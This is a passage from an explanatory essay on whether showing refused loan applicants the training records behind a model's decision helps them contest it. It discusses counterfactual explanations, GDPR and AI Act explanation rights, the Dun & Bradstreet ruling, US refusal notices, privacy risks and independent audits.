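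Huang and Grote can accommodate the wrong record more easily, because they accept any information that gives her a serious case for review. For errors in the input data, they recommend simply asking applicants to confirm what the lender has on file about them. The equivalent for training data would be to ask A to do the same.

### Why a counterfactual may not be enough

Both papers argue that counterfactual explanations are weaker grounds for contesting a decision than researchers have assumed, but they give different reasons.

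Freiesleben and colleagues consider someone who learns that a nearly identical applicant would have got the loan. She may feel that similar people should get the same decision, and often she will be right, though a lender can refuse someone aged 17 and approve someone aged 18. Even when she is right, it follows only that the model has misjudged one of the two, and the mistake may be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for two other popular kinds of explanation. They conclude that all three can show only that there is an error somewhere near the applicant, but most models have errors somewhere.

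The same objection applies to showing her D, the similar borrower who repaid. If the model would approve D and refuse her, one of these decisions may be wrong, but the mistake could be approving D. D's repayment doesn't settle this, since people with poor prospects sometimes repay. A flip set avoids this objection because it concerns her own decision, but by itself it shows only that the refusal depended on certain records, which might be accurate.

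Huang and Grote worry more that many counterfactuals are true of any refusal, so the lender can pick one that doesn't embarrass it. A rejected job applicant might be told that a doctorate would have got him an interview, when being white would have done so too. The number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of features that the employer shouldn't be using, because a model might reject white women and black men but accept white men. People also have to recognise the significance of what they are shown. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a model predicts that a vegan is at high risk of chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. He has thalassemia, a condition in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the pattern doesn't fit him, but he would need to know quite a lot about nutrition to point this out.

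They still think the right counterfactual can be powerful. If an employer rejected someone it would have interviewed had he been white, that alone can be grounds for demanding that it revoke the rejection. This mostly doesn't conflict with the view of Freiesleben and colleagues, who set discrimination aside and ask only whether the decision was accurate.

As a remedy, Huang and Grote suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the system. A lender could offer the same for training data. The applicant would name a record or a type of record, such as "everyone from my postcode", and learn what the model would have decided without it. That would also stop the lender from choosing which flip set the applicant sees. Each question could require a new training run, so unless the model is simple, the lender would have to screen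 questions with influence estimates and retrain only for the promising ones.

### What does the law require?

As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States has a general rule requiring lenders to show refused applicants the training examples behind a decision.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with some exceptions. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, they can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

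Lawyers long disagreed about whether this included an explanation of an individual decision. Mostowy (2020), in *Explaining Opaque AI Decisions, Legally*, argued that it did, because the right to contest a decision implies a right to have it explained. Mostowy listed typical cases from the training data as one way to explain a decision, but thought that counterfactuals and explanations that let people experiment with the model fitted Article 22 better.

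The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the main question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The information CK then received suggested that her credit was very good, the opposite of what the company had concluded.

The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The explanation had to enable her to understand which of her personal data the system had used and to contest the result. If the real assessment differed from the one she had been told about, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference.

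A list of past borrowers probably wouldn't meet this standard by itself, because it doesn't show how the lender used the applicant's own data, but it could be a useful addition. The words "actually applied" also seem to count against explanations unconnected to the model, such as a list of precedents the lender assembled afterwards to defend a refusal. An explanation drawn from a stand-in model would be vulnerable for the same reason if the stand-in reached a different decision, much as the information given to CK pointed to a different result.

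The judges added that it could be sufficient to tell someone how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The Court said that the main purpose of the information is to let people contest decisions, but both 2026 papers find this kind of explanation inadequate for that purpose. Freiesleben and colleagues read the GDPR more generously, arguing that people may already have a right to test the model on alternative inputs and to learn whether equally good models give conflicting results for them.

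The part of the judgment closest to example-based explanation concerned proof. An expert for the Austrian court had proposed that Dun & Bradstreet disclose the scores of other people from the six months before and after CK's assessment, so that she could check whether it had applied the same rule to her. These scores were not training data, but they raise the same problem of confidentiality. The Court didn't order disclosure to CK, but ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal third parties' data or trade secrets must give the material to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. A country can't automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved. A court could presumably make a lender submit A's record in this way if it thought the record was necessary to explain the refusal.

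### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision, and of the main elements of that decision. It covers significant decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. In a credit decision, "main elements" most naturally means factors such as income or debt. An explanation could also include training examples, but the wording doesn't require them.

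The 2026 amendment to the Act did not change the start date of Article 86, which is 2 August 2026. Eduverse's copy of the amended timetable, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, gives this as the general date and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. A legal briefing, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the same date for provisions that were not yet in force and that the amendment did not postpone.

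However, the amendment did postpone the part of the Act that contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. That part applies to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. A lender could argue that its system doesn't legally count as high-risk until then, so nobody can use Article 86 against it. An applicant could reply that Annex III already names credit assessment and that legislators would have postponed Article 86 if they had meant to, and a court may have to decide.

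The Act may eventually help more directly with the wrong record. The amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of laws, keeps Article 10's requirement that developers train high-risk systems on data that meet quality criteria, including being as free of errors as possible. But regulators enforce this requirement, it is in the postponed part of the Act, and one false default among 20,000 records wouldn't necessarily breach it.

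### American refusal notices

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle applicants who are refused credit to the specific principal reasons. These reasons must relate to factors that the lender actually considered or scored. Another person's loan is not a factor in that sense, even if it influenced the model, so a lender could send a list of supporting examples along with the reasons but not in place of them.

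The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 explaining that lenders who use complex algorithms still have to give specific reasons. The circulars are only guidance on a duty that comes from the statute and the regulation, so the duty would remain if the bureau withdrew them.

### Other people's records

A lender might have no right to show A's record to the applicant, even if it wanted to. A borrowed money but never agreed to have that record included in a stranger's refusal letter. In their discussion of continuity, Freiesleben and colleagues write that real people who got the other decision would be a reasonable basis for comparison. They use artificial cases instead because showing real people raises privacy concerns.

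The applicant recognised A because she knew A. An attacker could go further by submitting someone's details as a new application and checking whether that person appears among the examples. If so, the person is in the lender's file and has evidently borrowed from the lender.

In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021), Shokri, Strobel and Zick found that someone who can request explanations consisting of influential training records can use them to reconstruct significant parts of the training set. Minorities and unusual cases were more exposed, which fits the tendency of outliers to appear on many lists of influential records.

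Methods that avoid outliers expose more of the training data. RelatIF's lists for handwritten digits drew on almost six times as many training images as the lists from ordinary influence functions. If those images had been borrowers' files, RelatIF would have given better explanations but revealed almost six times as many people's files.

A lender can reduce the risk by limiting the number of requests, giving ranges instead of exact figures, or describing what a group of borrowers has in common. But each of these measures makes it harder for the applicant to notice an error in a particular record. She spotted the error about A only because the file was specific enough for her to recognise A.

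### Who chooses the examples?

The lender usually computes the explanation, and it can choose a convenient one without falsifying anything. It can pick the attribution method, the damping constant and the saved checkpoints. It can show A's record and leave out B's, although each is a flip set. It can call the same ten borrowers "supporting" or "opposing" depending on which answer it measures them against. Huang and Grote discuss this danger for counterfactuals and call it "explanation hacking", a term they take from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh.

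The people who supply the data can distort the scores too. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) studied organisations that train a model together without sharing their raw data. Each organisation receives a score for how much it contributed, which might determine its payment. The researchers report that one participant could raise its own score substantially by adding small batches of artificial data to its training, and that many honest participants' shares of the credit fell. The shared model stayed as accurate as before, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the manipulation.

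The attack shows that a model can pass its usual tests while the account of whose data shaped it is badly wrong. If several banks trained a credit model together, an applicant who wanted to know whose records had counted against her couldn't rely on the model's accuracy as evidence that the answer was right. But the scores measured whole organisations' contributions to a model's general performance, so the attack doesn't show that anyone can move borrower A up or down the list for one refusal.

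### Letting someone else check

An applicant who receives a list of supporting examples can't verify any of it, including whether the borrowers on it exist. She doesn't have the other 19,990 records, the training code or the random seed, and she couldn't afford to retrain a large model anyway.

An auditor with access to the lender's systems could do most of this for her, and could do it without showing her anyone's file. In a case like hers, the auditor would:

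1. Obtain the training data, code and settings exactly as they were when the lender refused her.
2. Retrain the model without changes, to confirm that it still refuses her.
3. Calculate the leading supporting and opposing examples independently of the lender.
4. Check those records against the original documents and correct any errors on either side.
5. Retrain on the corrected data, with several seeds if the result depends on them.

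The auditor could then write to her that the lender has corrected errors in the file and that the corrected model would approve her loan. That would be more useful to her than A's record, and it would reveal much less about A. For penalized logistic regression on 20,000 records, the computing would cost almost nothing, and most of the expense would be in checking the documents.

The first step is possible only if the lender has kept everything. European regulators are acquiring powers that could help. Under the amendment to the AI Act published on EUR-Lex, the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, may order companies to give it access to their systems, require them to retain data and documents, and appoint independent auditors. But these powers mainly cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that are part of very large online platforms or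 search engines, so they do not cover an ordinary bank's credit model. National regulators will supervise most such models, and the Act entitles them to see the training data of high-risk systems where they need it for their work. None of this gives an applicant the right to have her refusal audited, although she can complain to the regulator.

For a large neural network, even one full retraining may be too expensive for a dispute about a single loan. The auditor could still establish whether A's record was wrong and estimate whether it supported the refusal, but couldn't say with confidence what the lender would have decided without the error. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that it may be questionable whether a decision-maker should automate decisions at all if it can't give people enough support to contest them. Less drastically, a lender that finds an error among the applicant's leading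 examples but can't afford to find out whether it mattered can tell her so and have a loan officer decide her application again from the beginning.
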